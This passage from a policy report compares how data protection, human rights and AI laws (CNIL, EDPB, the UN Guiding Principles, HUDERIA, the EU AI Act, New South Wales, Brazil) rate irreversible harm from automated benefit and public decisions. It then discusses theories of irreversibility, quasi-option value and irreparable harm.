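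The template also addresses the offsetting problem, but only in a footnote to the likelihood and severity columns. Under it, a risk may be unacceptable if its potential severity is very high, "even when its likelihood of occurring is low". The office could no longer rely on a product of 4 alone. But the word "may" leaves the decision with the controller, and the footnote doesn't mention permanence. The EDPB's examples of factors that can raise a rating include a very large number of people and their vulnerability, but not how long the harm would last.

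Controllers can also keep their own rating method, which often has two to five levels per scale. On a two-level scale, a serious but temporary loss and a permanent one would probably share the top level. At the end of the assessment, controllers choose whether to abandon the processing, consult the regulator, or approve the processing with or without conditions.

Organisations can choose whether to use the template. The EDPB (2026) accepted comments until 9 June and plans to finalise the template after that. National regulators are then due to adopt it as their only template or make their own templates compatible with it.

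### Automated decisions under the new UK rules

Fraud scores like the one in the example are already used in the United Kingdom, which has its own version of the GDPR. By November 2025, a public register of government algorithms listed more than 100 systems, including tools for detecting welfare fraud and for scoring risk in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The Department for Work and Pensions estimates that its algorithms for detecting Universal Credit fraud could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. Both figures appear in the draft impact assessment for the *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

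The guidance follows the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which gives organisations more freedom to make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement if they provide safeguards for the people affected. UK law previously prohibited such decisions except under specific conditions.

The change matters most for lasting harm, because a right to contest a decision can't undo a permanent loss. The rules also apply only when no human is meaningfully involved, so if an officer properly reviews each fraud score, the decision falls outside them, however long its effects last. The ICO acknowledges that oversight varies widely between organisations, and the draft guidance is partly meant to clarify when human involvement counts as meaningful.

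### Is severity defined well enough?

Critics argue that official DPIA guides explain how to organise an assessment better than how to analyse the risks. The French guide fits that description, with about two pages on its severity scale and more than ninety on its catalogue of safeguards, which range from encryption to door locks.

The examples don't make up for the lack of definitions, because some are hard to reconcile with their grades. CNIL lists inadequate care for a dependent person as negligible and gives disability as an example of the "minor but real harm" in grade 2. Loss of housing is grade 3, but inability to relocate is grade 4. The scale also has no explicit rule for combining harms. Losing a job, a home or a marriage is grade 3, yet someone who loses all three because of one false accusation may never recover. An assessor could justify grade 4 from its general description,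 but one who goes through the examples one by one would stop at grade 3.

One reply is that the grid is meant to guide judgment, not replace it. CNIL warns that its examples "can be very different depending on the context" and asks assessors to justify each rating. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *The Role of Risk Management in Data Protection* (2014) describes risk management as a balancing test that helps organisations set priorities without altering anyone's rights. On this view, a precise definition would give false confidence, and the written reasons matter more than the number. Flexibility also lets a small charity and a national benefits agency use the same kind of assessment.

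This is convincing when an organisation uses the grid to decide which weakness to fix first, but less so for the duty to consult, because the controller's own rating largely determines whether a regulator examines the system before it starts. Unlike Canadian departments, controllers don't have to publish their DPIAs. If a benefits office rates a ruinous debt as 3 instead of 4, or its likelihood as 1 instead of 2, claimants may never see the rating or have a chance to dispute it.

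Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template* describes a proposed EU regulation under which the EDPB would write a common DPIA methodology as well as a template. The European Commission would then review both, change them if necessary and adopt them by an implementing act. If the proposal becomes law, the EDPB will have to take a position on questions that its current template leaves to controllers, such as how many severity grades to use and whether losing a home belongs in the highest grade.

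## How do human rights frameworks and AI laws grade harm that cannot be remedied?

The United Nations gave companies a test for judging harm to people before governments began to score algorithms, and that test considers whether the harm can be remedied. European guidance on AI and human rights builds on it. Legislators and officials have tried other approaches, including a list of high-risk uses in the EU and an automatic high rating in New South Wales. The original text of a pending AI bill in Brazil included a rule for cases where there is little evidence of permanent harm.

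### The UN test for companies

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. Under their official commentary, the severity of an impact depends on its scale, its scope and its "irremediable character". Scale is how grave the impact is. Scope is how many people it affects or will affect, including people whom environmental damage harms years later. An impact is irremediable to the extent that nobody can return the people affected to a situation at least equivalent to the one they were in before. Money counts as a remedy only to the extent that it can do this.

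A company can fail this test even if it reverses what it did. If a factory leaks solvent into a village well, the owner can quickly close the valve, but a child who drank the water for two years may stay ill. Other harms can be remedied even though the action can't be reversed. If a contractor demolishes the wrong house, nobody can undo the demolition, but a comparable house nearby might leave the family in an equivalent position.

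Canada's question about "impacts resulting from the decision" could be read the same way. But staff at the immigration department relied partly on recourse when they answered "Reversible" for the work permit tools. Under the UN test, they would also have to consider what happened to a refused applicant in the meantime, such as whether the employer hired someone else, since a new work permit would not bring back the job.

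An impact can be severe without having all three characteristics, so an irremediable injury to a single worker can qualify. Canada's proposed description of Level IV, by contrast, is "very high, irreversible and perpetual", which suggests that an impact must be all three.

Irremediability also affects which impacts a company should address first. Under Principle 24, a company that can't address everything at once should start with the impacts that are most severe or that a delay would make irremediable. For example, an employer can still pay overdue wages next month, but workers who breathe silica dust may permanently lose lung function. The principle doesn't mention likelihood.

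This works well for setting priorities but less well for deciding how much oversight a system needs, because the commentary treats severity as relative to the other impacts the same company has found. A company whose worst impact is a late refund would rank the refund first, but its "most severe" impact would have little in common with a mining company's.

### The Council of Europe's method for AI

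The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has adapted the UN criteria to AI. Under its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a project team maps a system's context and possible impacts, consults the people affected where appropriate, assesses each impact and plans how to reduce it. For each impact and each affected group, the team considers probability and severity, which consists of scale, scope and reversibility.

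The drafters use "reversibility" in the UN sense, as the possibility of restoring people to their previous situation or an equivalent one, and note that other frameworks call this "remediability". They also link it to the effort needed to overcome a harm, which can depend on a person's age and social position. A mistaken refusal might therefore be reversible for one group and practically irreversible for another. Canada's questionnaire allows only one answer for the whole system, so staff can record that difference only in the text box.

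Duration is part of scope, along with the number of people affected. A single rating for scope can hide lasting harm, because a team could give the same grade to a week's delay for a million people and a lifelong loss for a hundred. A separate list of risk factors includes a question about the longest period over which a system could affect people, but its short-term example is a chatbot that a housing office uses to answer tenants' questions about rent arrears and eviction notices. If the chatbot gives a tenant the wrong deadline for contesting an eviction, the effects may last for years, even if the conversation takes two minutes.

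Teams also consider whether a system could contribute to wider harm in combination with similar systems, and whether its effects could accumulate for people in the future. For democracy and the rule of law, the drafters suggest paying attention to widespread and long-lasting effects on institutions and society. An assessor who followed this advice would be more likely to notice a gradual loss that no single decision causes.

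HUDERIA doesn't contain a formula or a threshold. Teams can combine its four variables using numbers, a matrix or written rules, and the method has no legal force. Under HUDERIA, teams should first try to avoid harm, then reduce it, then restore the people affected and, last, compensate them. They should also consider early on whether to build the system at all. Even so, two teams could identify the same irreversible impact, and one could abandon its system while the other wrote a mitigation plan. The Council of Europe chose this flexibility so that countries could fit the method to their own laws, but it leaves "severe" without a common meaning across assessments.

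### Reversibility in the EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act is binding, but the relevant test applies to categories of use rather than individual systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as evaluating whether people qualify for public benefits. According to *Article 7* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the European Commission can add a use if it falls within one of the annex's areas and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of the uses already listed.

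The Commission has eleven criteria for judging this. One is how far an outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means available to correct or reverse it, according to the copy of the Act published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Under the Act, outcomes that harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily corrigible or reversible.

Under this rule, a harm does not count as reversible just because the person can appeal. Another criterion still requires the Commission to consider whether EU law already provides effective redress, but it excludes claims for damages. Possible compensation therefore has little effect on the assessment, as in the UN test.

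The rule also means that the reversibility criterion barely distinguishes between candidate uses. The Commission can add only uses that pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the Act already classes those harms as not easily reversible, so nearly every candidate will get the same answer. The criterion can't separate a use that might unlawfully delay someone's benefit for a week from one that might cause someone to lose a kidney. This is a ceiling effect, since "not easily reversible" covers both harm that is awkward to undo and harm that is impossible to undo.

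Finer grades for reversibility may add little to the EU AI Act, because all the uses in Annex III belong to one high-risk category with largely the same duties, and a finer grade would rarely change what a developer has to do. The Act's reversibility criterion stops people from dismissing a harm as easily reversible. This is useful when the only decision is whether a use belongs on the list, but the criterion would be a poor model for a scale with four levels.

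None of the eleven criteria is about how long a harm lasts. Likelihood comes in through the Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. (The Act has separate rules on systemic risk and serious incidents.)

### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the Act requires some organisations that use AI systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The requirement covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to assess certain insurance risks, according to *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) by CECU, a Spanish consumer federation. CECU describes it as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond submitting a completed template, which the EU's AI Office is to provide.

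The organisation has to describe how it will use the system, which groups the system could affect, the specific risks of harm to them, and its plans for human oversight and for responding if harm occurs. It doesn't have to grade how severe those risks are or record whether the harm could be remedied. It has to state how long it intends to use the system, but not how long the harm could last. Data protection guidance has the same gap.

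After the assessment, the organisation notifies the national market surveillance authority of the results. It doesn't need the authority's approval to go ahead, even if it has identified a risk of permanent harm.

Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 (European Union, 2026) amended the Act and postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III uses, including Article 27, to 2 December 2027.

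### Rating gravity and effort separately

Article 27 doesn't prescribe a rating method, so legal scholars have proposed their own. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out the main elements of a model template. In Mantelero's approach, an assessor considers each affected right separately. Severity combines the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to overcome it, and likelihood combines the probability of the harm with the share of the population exposed to it.

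Rating gravity and effort separately preserves information that CNIL's single severity grade loses. An assessor can record a grave harm that people overcome quickly, or a milder one that they never overcome. The result then depends on how the method combines the two ratings.

FRIAct, a related method in the journal MediaLaws (2025), shows the difficulty in numbers. It uses a questionnaire and a matrix to score the effects of a system on each right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The matrix that MediaLaws (2025) published for a system called LoanLens covers nine rights, including these four:

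| Right | Intensity | Effort of remediation | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Family and professional life | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Rights of the elderly | 7 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Liberty and security | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Severity is the average of the other two columns, intensity and effort. For human dignity, that is (10 + 2) ÷ 2 = 6. A harm with an intensity of 2 and an effort of 10 would also get 6. If 10 is the top of both scales, the method gives the same severity to an extreme harm that is easy to remedy and a slight one that is nearly impossible to remedy.

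The assessors then rated the probability at 1 for every right, which gave human dignity an overall "impact significance" of 6%. Significance appears to be severity multiplied by probability. If so, raising the effort for human dignity from 2 to 10 would raise severity to 10 but significance only to 10%. A harm with a severity of 4 and a probability of 3 would score 12%, so an extreme harm that nobody could remedy would rank below a moderate one that was somewhat more likely.

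All nine rights in the matrix have an effort of 2, so this column lowers every severity rating without changing their order. Damage to a person's dignity, family life and property seems unlikely to take the same effort to repair. The rating makes more sense if it describes the lender's effort, since a lender can easily reconsider a refused loan. But the borrower may need two years to recover, or may have lost a house to another buyer. An assessor who uses "effort" to measure irreversibility has to decide whose effort to rate.

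Some legal scholars object more fundamentally that a right is either respected or violated, and that terms such as "gravity" and "intensity" are too vague to measure an interference. But courts weigh how serious an interference is when they decide whether it is proportionate, so some grading seems unavoidable. The objection is still a reason for assessors to check whether a use is lawful before they rate it, because a low score can't make a violation acceptable.

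### Irreversible harm as a default high risk in New South Wales

The mandatory AI Assessment Framework in New South Wales, an Australian state, treats uses of AI as high-risk by default if their harm could be irreversible, so possible irreversibility counts for more than a few points in a total. The same default applies to uses that inherently involve health, safety or fundamental rights. The state government redesigned the framework with help from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. CSIRO's *Building Trust in Government AI*, written by the framework's designers, distinguishes intrinsic risks, which exist whether a human, ordinary software or AI performs a task, from design risks, which depend on how an agency builds the system. It classes irreversibility of harm as an intrinsic risk.

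The New South Wales framework puts redress and correctability among the design risks. An agency can reduce a design risk by adding an appeal process, but the intrinsic risk remains. Recourse therefore can't count twice, as it can in Canada's questionnaire. For example, an agency that might wrongly remove a child from a family couldn't rate that harm as reversible because it provides a complaints form.

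The default also works as an override, so one answer can put a system in the top category whatever its total score. The framework combines a cumulative score with rules about intrinsic risk and dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data without redress. A mismatch between the score and the rules helps identify unusual cases. The designers moved away from rating likelihood against impact, so an agency can't offset a permanent harm by calling it unlikely.

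The initial assessment has 16 questions and takes about 15 minutes, according to Digital NSW, the state government's digital service. It calculates a risk rating from agencies' answers. The previous assessment could take more than 40 hours and relied on agencies to rate their own risk. Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants, reports that high-risk and critical systems go to an AI Review Committee, and that agencies can't decide on their own that no further steps are needed.

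The evidence that the rules work is limited. CSIRO's team tested them on more than 2,400 use cases, including 20 reference cases with an expected rating, and found that they consistently identified the high-risk ones. But some reference cases came from examples in the EU AI Act, which also informed the framework, so the test was not fully independent. CSIRO doesn't report error rates or define how likely or serious an irreversible harm must be to trigger the default. Almost any decision about a person could cause some permanent loss, so a broad reading would make most public services high-risk. A narrow reading might exclude the losses that officials find hardest to foresee.

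An override also protects people only if officials have to assess the system. In *Are We Regulating the Right Digital Systems?*, Bello y Villarino, Weatherall and colleagues (2025) studied 163 automated decision-making systems in New South Wales under the 2024 version of the framework, which covered only AI. Of the systems that would count as high-risk, three-fifths didn't meet the EU's definition of AI and could therefore escape mandatory assessment. Canada's directive does better here because it includes simple rule-based systems. The new distinction between intrinsic and design risks could help New South Wales extend its assessment to ordinary software, but the framework is still mandatory only for AI.

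The *Appendix* to the Australian federal government's assessment tool includes "widespread irreversible ongoing compromises" among its descriptions of severe consequences for access to services. An official could read this as requiring a harm to be widespread as well as permanent, which would exclude a permanent loss for a few people.

### Brazil's rule for weak evidence

The original text of Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, invoked the precautionary principle for systems that could cause irreversible impacts or ones that are difficult to reverse ("impactos irreversíveis ou de difícil reversão"). Impact assessments for those systems would also have to consider incipient, incomplete or speculative evidence ("evidências incipientes, incompletas ou especulativas").

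Brazil's approach is close to the opposite of Canada's rule that staff who don't know an answer choose the lowest-scoring option. A Canadian official with one worrying report and no proof could select "Reversible" and leave the report out, while a Brazilian assessor would have had to consider it. Brazil's reasoning is sound because waiting for better evidence is more dangerous when harm that occurs in the meantime can't be undone.

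Speculative evidence has no natural limit, because someone can imagine a route from almost any system to a permanent harm. The rule required assessors to consider such evidence but didn't specify how much weight to give it, and it didn't raise the system's rating or prevent its use. An assessor could have complied by recording a concern and explaining why it was unconvincing. Even that would have been better than a blank text box, since a regulator could later check the explanation.

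The bill's article on impact assessments no longer contains the rule on incipient or speculative evidence. Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a research and advocacy organisation, quoted Article 25 as it stood in October 2025. The article would require developers or users of high-risk systems to assess risks and benefits to fundamental rights, measures to reduce the risks, and how well those measures work. Data Privacy Brasil proposed a minimum methodology that would include the number of people affected and the effort needed to mitigate adverse consequences, but not the evidence rule. The regulator might be able to reintroduce the idea, because it would set general criteria for assessments.

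For now, no Brazilian organisation has to follow either version. The Senate has passed the bill, but the Chamber of Deputies postponed its vote until after the 2026 elections, as Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported in July. On 1 October, the Chamber was still discussing the bill, along with 37 attached proposals, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

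The following table compares these regimes with Canada's questionnaire and the DPIA.

| Regime | Unit assessed | Role of reversibility | Role of duration | Role of likelihood | Consequence of a top rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's AIA | A system used in decisions about clients | One question, apparently worth 1 to 4 points | One question, apparently worth 1 to 4 points | Not part of either question | Two expert reviewers, a human final decision and Treasury Board approval |
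| DPIA | A use of personal data | Part of severity | Part of severity | Combined with severity | Consultation with the regulator if residual risk is high |
| UN Guiding Principles | Each impact of a company | One of three parts of severity | No separate role | Not part of severity | The company deals with the impact first |
| HUDERIA | Each impact on each affected group | One of three parts of severity | Part of scope | A separate variable, with no fixed formula | None fixed; the team may abandon the system |
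| AI Act, Article 7 | A category of use | One of eleven criteria, with a fixed answer for harm to health, safety or rights | None | Part of the definition of risk | The Commission may add the use to the high-risk list |
| AI Act, Article 27 | One organisation's use of a high-risk system | None specified | Covers only the period of use | No rating required | No ratings; the organisation notifies the authority of its results |
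| Mantelero's method | Each affected right | Rated as the effort needed to overcome the harm | No separate rating | Probability combined with exposure | None in law |
| New South Wales framework | An AI use case | Possible irreversible harm means high risk by default | Not a listed dimension | Not weighed against impact | Referral to the AI Review Committee |
| Brazil's bill, 2023 text | A high-risk system | Requires assessors to consider weak evidence too | None in the evidence rule | Recorded, without a formula | None attached to the evidence rule |

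## What does it mean for a harm to be irreversible?

All of these regimes rely on the word "irreversible", which literally applies to every event because nobody can change the past. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that someone who plays tennis instead of working has lost that afternoon for good. On this reading, officials would have to choose "Irreversible" for every system they assess, and the answer would carry no information. The opposite reading, which counts a harm as irreversible only if unlimited time and money could not repair it, is no more useful. Given both, people could replace almost anything, even a forest, so little short of a death would count.

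A useful criterion for irreversibility has to specify what someone must restore, who must do it, at what cost and by when. Suppose a council's contractor tows away a plumber's van by mistake and crushes it. The council can reverse the harm if she only needs a van of the same age and size, but not if she needs that particular van because it was her grandfather's. A replacement that arrives in June is little help if she loses her customers in April, and if she has to sue the council to get it, the lawyer may cost more than the van.

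Even scientists who rely on the concept of irreversibility often don't define it. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 91 papers in which one of the two terms played a key role, and 74.7% gave no definition. Some of the papers used "irreversible" in an absolute sense, for permanent losses such as extinction. Others used it relative to a period that matters to people, so the melting of an ice sheet could be irreversible for a society but reversible over geological time.

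Whether a harm counts as irreversible can depend on the period used to judge recovery. In its fifth assessment, the UN's climate science panel called a change irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the change took. In its sixth, it compared recovery with "the time scale of interest" instead. As Buhr and colleagues note, someone then has to decide whose interest counts. A four-month correction may seem quick to a benefits office that reports once a year, but not to a claimant who has rent due every month.

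### Sunstein's two senses

Sunstein argues that people who worry about irreversible harm usually have one of two things in mind. One is the loss of something that nothing else can replace, including any amount of money, such as a species of tiger. He calls such losses incommensurable, meaning that people don't value what they have lost on the same scale as money. This doesn't make what they lost infinitely valuable. People spend a limited amount on protecting a beach, and they take some precautions for their children but not others.

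The other meaning of irreversibility is the loss of future options. Someone who takes a permanent step gives up the chance to choose differently after learning more. What they lose doesn't have to be unique or precious. For example, economists treat advertising spending as irreversible because a firm can't recover the money.

The two senses lead to different advice. If the concern is losing options, it can be worth paying extra to keep them open, and economists can estimate how much. If the concern is losing unique goods, Sunstein thinks it calls for a certain way of thinking about the loss but no particular precaution. Spiekermann's *Irreversible loss* (2022) gives two similar reasons for avoiding some irreversible losses and adds a third, that people alive now may owe it to future generations.

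For an impact assessment, it also matters whose options are at stake. A department that can quickly switch off a fraud model keeps nearly all of its options, while a claimant who sold her car to get through a suspension of payments has fewer than before. Two officials who agree on the facts could therefore answer differently, one choosing "Reversible" with the department in mind and the other "Difficult to reverse" with the claimant in mind. The Canadian question is about the effects of the decision, which favours considering the claimant's options, but its wording doesn't rule out considering the department's.

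### Why waiting can be worth paying for

Economists had noted that people will pay to keep an option they may never use, such as visiting a wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, identified a different value, that of being able to learn more before taking an irreversible step. In their example, as Sunstein retells it, the authorities must either keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging, and they don't yet know how the benefits compare. Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of keeping the forest until more is known "quasi-option value", to distinguish it from the older idea. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument as a choice over two periods, which the invented figures below illustrate.

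Logging brings in $10 million in each period. The standing forest is worth $8 million in the first period. In the second, it will be worth either $2 million or $16 million, with equal probability, which is $9 million on average. The authorities learn which it is at the start of the second period. If they have already logged the forest, the news is of no use to them. (The figures ignore interest.)

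| Plan | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Keep the forest now, and settle today what to do later | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Keep the forest now, and decide after the news | 8 | 13 | 21 |

In the second row, the authorities plan to log in the second period because logging is worth 10 then and the forest is worth only 9 on average. In the third row, they wait to find out what the forest is worth. If it is worth 16, they keep it, and if it is worth 2, they log it and earn 10. The average of 16 and 10 is 13.

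The quasi-option value is the difference between the last two rows, $3 million. It is enough to change the decision, because logging now beats the second plan but loses to the third. In general, if F is the value of the forest in the second period and L is the value of logging,

quasi-option value = average of max(F, L) − max(average F, average L)

This can't be negative, because someone who chooses the better use after hearing the news does at least as well, on average, as someone who must choose beforehand. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, used the averages, as in the second row.

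The $3 million comes entirely from the authorities being able to act on what they learn. It doesn't depend on their disliking risk, because they value an even chance of $16 million or $2 million at its average, $9 million.

The result depends on logging being irreversible. If the authorities could restore a logged forest instantly and for free, they could log first and still choose after the news, for a total of 10 + 13 = 23, and would have no reason to wait. The result also depends on learning something, because a delay gains nothing if no news is coming. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises on economic policy, describes quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

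A positive quasi-option value doesn't always justify waiting. If the standing forest were worth $6 million in the first period instead of $8 million, the third plan would bring in $19 million. The authorities should then log now, although the quasi-option value would still be $3 million.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, observe that Arrow and Fisher also assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. With an automated system, that is only partly true. A department can run a model beside its officers for six months, without acting on the results, to learn how often those results differ from the officers' decisions. But to learn what a wrongful refusal does to people, it would have to follow up the refusals its officers have already made.

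Waiting can also cause permanent losses, so Sunstein writes of "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so the judge Richard Posner argued that early cuts in emissions buy an option to slow warming more cheaply later. But money spent on cleaner equipment can't be recovered either, and some economists have concluded that countries should therefore invest less until they know more. Sunstein answers that the right choice depends on the size and likelihood of the losses on each side. The same comparison applies to a tool that would pay benefits two months sooner, because an assessor who counts only the harm the tool might do will miss the people who fall into debt while they wait for an officer.

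### Degrees of reversibility

Most real cases fall between reversible and irreversible, and they can differ in more than one respect. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word. For each, he asks what it applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or partly a value judgment. The thermodynamic sense is of little use on a scoring form, since no real physical process is completely reversible. Most people would say that a broken hand has healed if the patient regains full use of it, even though the bone never returns to exactly its earlier state.

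Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, defines reversibility as "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a ...". It declines by degrees from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end. The degree depends on how long the impacts last, what it costs to revoke them, and how far something else can substitute for what people lost.

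Substitution depends on whether people value a thing for what it does or for being that particular thing. If a tenant loses her flat, another with the same rent and number of rooms performs the same function. But if her mother lived next door to the first flat and her son could walk to school from it, the second may be a poor substitute. Verbruggen treats this as a matter of how much weight to give each kind of value. Once someone has set those weights, they can measure the cost of revoking an action over time. This order seems right for an assessor too, because an estimate of the cost of repairing a harm means little until someone has decided what the repair should restore.

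The four Canadian answers form one scale, but they mix two measures. "Likely reversible" describes the chance that a reversal succeeds, while "Difficult to reverse" describes the effort it takes. If a department is almost certain to correct an error, but only after a year of hearings, both answers fit, even though they apparently differ by a point.

Some effects also end without anyone reversing them. The online essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* separates effects that fade by default once people stop causing them from effects that people could undo if they tried. A bruise fades on its own, but a false entry in a criminal record stays until a clerk removes it. An official who counts on that removal is relying on someone to notice the error, which is much less certain than waiting for an effect to fade.

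### When permanence matters

An irreversible change isn't necessarily bad. Someone who learns to read can't easily unlearn it, and Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but doesn't justify special precautions. He objects to treating irreversibility as a sufficient reason for precaution. The change must also be for the worse and large enough to matter. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a UN statement on the environment and development, refers to "serious or irreversible damage", and the "or" means that even a trivial loss would qualify if it were permanent.

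The word "irreversible" often carries a judgment. Buhr and colleagues found that environmental scientists use it to describe a change, to imply that the change is undesirable, and sometimes to convey urgency. Officials answering the Canadian question face the same ambiguity, since it asks about "impacts", not harms. For a system that only grants permanent residence, one official might answer "Irreversible" because the grant is meant to last, and another might answer "Reversible" because nobody is worse off.

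If permanence matters only in proportion to the harm, it works as what Sunstein calls "a kind of amplifier". That is a reason not to add points for it separately, because an "Irreversible" answer would then add the same few points whether the person has lost a tooth or the use of both legs. Multiplying the size of the harm to account for permanence would fit Sunstein's account better, though someone would still have to choose the multiplier.

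Sunstein accepts that irreversibility is just another word for seriousness when it refers to a harm's permanence or size. He thinks the concept adds something distinctive only when it refers to options that a decision closes off or to goods that money can't replace.

### The legal test of irreparable harm

US courts have long used a related concept, irreparable harm, in deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, an order that holds things as they are while a case continues. The claimant must show that irreparable harm is likely without the order. Whether harm counts as irreparable depends mainly on whether money could compensate for it later. A builder who loses $40,000 because a supplier breaks a contract can usually wait for damages, but a neighbour whose 200-year-old oak is about to be cut down can't, because money wouldn't replace the tree.

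Some appeals courts used to presume that environmental harm was irreparable. Sunstein reports that the Supreme Court rejected this presumption in 1987, in a case from Alaska, but also said that environmental injury "can seldom be adequately remedied by money damages". The Court described such injury as often permanent "or at least of long duration", and therefore irreparable. An impact assessment needs to consider separately whether a harm is permanent, how long it lasts, and whether money can compensate for it. A destroyed delivery van is a permanent loss, but one that is easy to compensate. Other losses last for years but can then be fully repaired.

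Whether money can make up for a harm is also harder to judge than it seems. According to Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, a loss can be irreparable because nothing would restore the earlier situation, because what can be done isn't enough, or because outsiders may never know whether it is enough. The third reason applies when an official repays a withheld benefit with interest, since the official can't see whether the claimant pawned a ring or skipped meals in the meantime. The documented cases suggest that a benefit refusal is harder to compensate than the missing sum alone would indicate.

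Courts require a harm to be serious as well as irreparable, and the judge weighs it against the harm that an injunction would cause. Before the Supreme Court's ruling, even the courts that favoured injunctions made an exception where the order itself would do irreparable damage, for example by closing a logging road that crews needed to remove diseased trees. An official filling in an impact assessment form doesn't take these further steps, so more depends on the single answer about reversibility.

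Stephen Breyer's argument in a 1989 case, when he was an appeals judge, applies almost directly to impact assessments. He reasoned that when an agency starts a project without the environmental analysis the law requires, the harm is the added risk that comes from deciding without the facts, because administrators are reluctant to tear down what they have already built. A department can be in a similar position once it has moved its experienced officers to other work. It can still switch the algorithmic system off, but nobody is left to process the claims.

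### Four cases that separate reversibility from duration

How long a harm lasts and whether it can be reversed are separate questions, although the Supreme Court's phrase suggests that a long harm and an irreversible one are much the same. The following invented cases show the difference, with the points that Canada's questionnaire would apparently assign for the two answers together.

| Case | Reversible? | Duration | Points |
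|---|---|---|---|
| A payment arrives three days late, and the recipient has savings | Yes | Brief | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| The police hold an innocent person for one night after a false match | No | Brief | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| A pension office underpays a wealthy retiree by $5 a month for ten years, then repays it with interest | Yes | Years | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| A hospital's triage system delays treatment, and the patient goes blind in one eye | No | Permanent | 4 + 4 = 8 |

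The police can release a person held overnight in a cell, delete the record, apologise and pay compensation, but the person has still spent the night locked up. If harms were scored only by duration, that night would look as minor as the late payment. The pension underpaid for ten years would look just as minor if harms were scored only by reversibility.

The harm in the pension case counts as reversible only because the retiree didn't need the money. A poorer pensioner might have gone without heating for ten winters, and repayment could not undo that. A long harm may therefore be reversible in the sense that someone can end it at any time, but the harm already done becomes harder to repair each month. Since duration often turns a reversible harm into an irreversible one, there is good reason to ask about both duration and reversibility.

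### Does scoring both count one thing twice?

Whether an irreversible harm also counts as perpetual depends on how the assessor measures duration. If duration runs until the person is back where they would have been without the harm, the wrongly detained person never gets there, so the harm is perpetual as well as irreversible and scores 8 instead of 5. Every irreversible harm then gets the top answer for duration, and the duration question adds points without adding information. Verbruggen's definition creates a similar overlap because he counts duration as one of the variables that determine reversibility. The climate panel defines irreversibility entirely by recovery time.

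The other way is to count how long the harmful condition itself lasts. The harm from the detention then lasts one night, or several months if the person develops a fear of going out. Reversibility covers what remains after the best available remedy. Duration and reversibility then measure different things, and a blind eye deserves points for both, because the patient lives with it every day and no treatment will restore the sight.

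The answers on reversibility and duration will still tend to rise together, but that alone isn't double counting. Tall people tend to be heavier, and a doctor has reason to record both height and weight. Double counting happens when a single fact, such as "the injury is permanent", is the whole basis for both answers. An additive score then gives permanence a hidden double weight. Under Canada's current scoring, this adds at most 3 points out of 169, and it partly offsets the low weight of each question. Clearer definitions would fix this better than dropping either question.

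### Three questions in place of one

A form could keep its question about duration, defined as the time the harmful condition lasts, and replace "is it reversible?" with these:

1. After every remedy that is actually available, what would the worst-affected people still lack, compared with their situation if the decision had been correct?
2. Who would have to notice the mistake and act on it, and what would the remedy cost each of them in money and effort?
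3. How many days after the decision does the loss become impossible to make good, and how many days does a correction usually take?

Suppose a city uses a model to decide on housing allowances, and the model wrongly refuses one to a tenant. The tenant would have to notice the error and appeal in writing, which takes two days off work and a trip to an advice centre. A successful appeal takes 90 days, but eviction comes after about 60. Back payment would then cover the arrears but wouldn't return a flat that the landlord had already let to someone else. The tenant's right to appeal is therefore a poor reason to call the harm reversible.

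## Are benefit denials as reversible as the assessments say?

In published Canadian assessments, staff often justify a low rating for irreversibility by pointing to a way of correcting the decision, such as a new application or an amended payment. But correcting a decision doesn't necessarily undo its harm. In Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan, authorities wrongly told people to repay benefits. These people had formal rights of appeal, yet many suffered losses that later refunds couldn't make up for.

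### What staff answered, and why

The table shows the answers for four Canadian systems.

| System | Reversibility | Duration | Reason given | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Employment Insurance model | Reversible | Brief | A one-time decision about old, inactive claims | II |
| Later Employment Insurance model | Reversible | Brief | None; the text describes the backlog | I |
| Work permit tools | Reversible | Months, with some effects lasting longer | Refused applicants can reapply or go to court, and the tools can't refuse anyone | II |
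| Pay assistant | Likely reversible | Brief | Agents can amend a wrong transaction | II |

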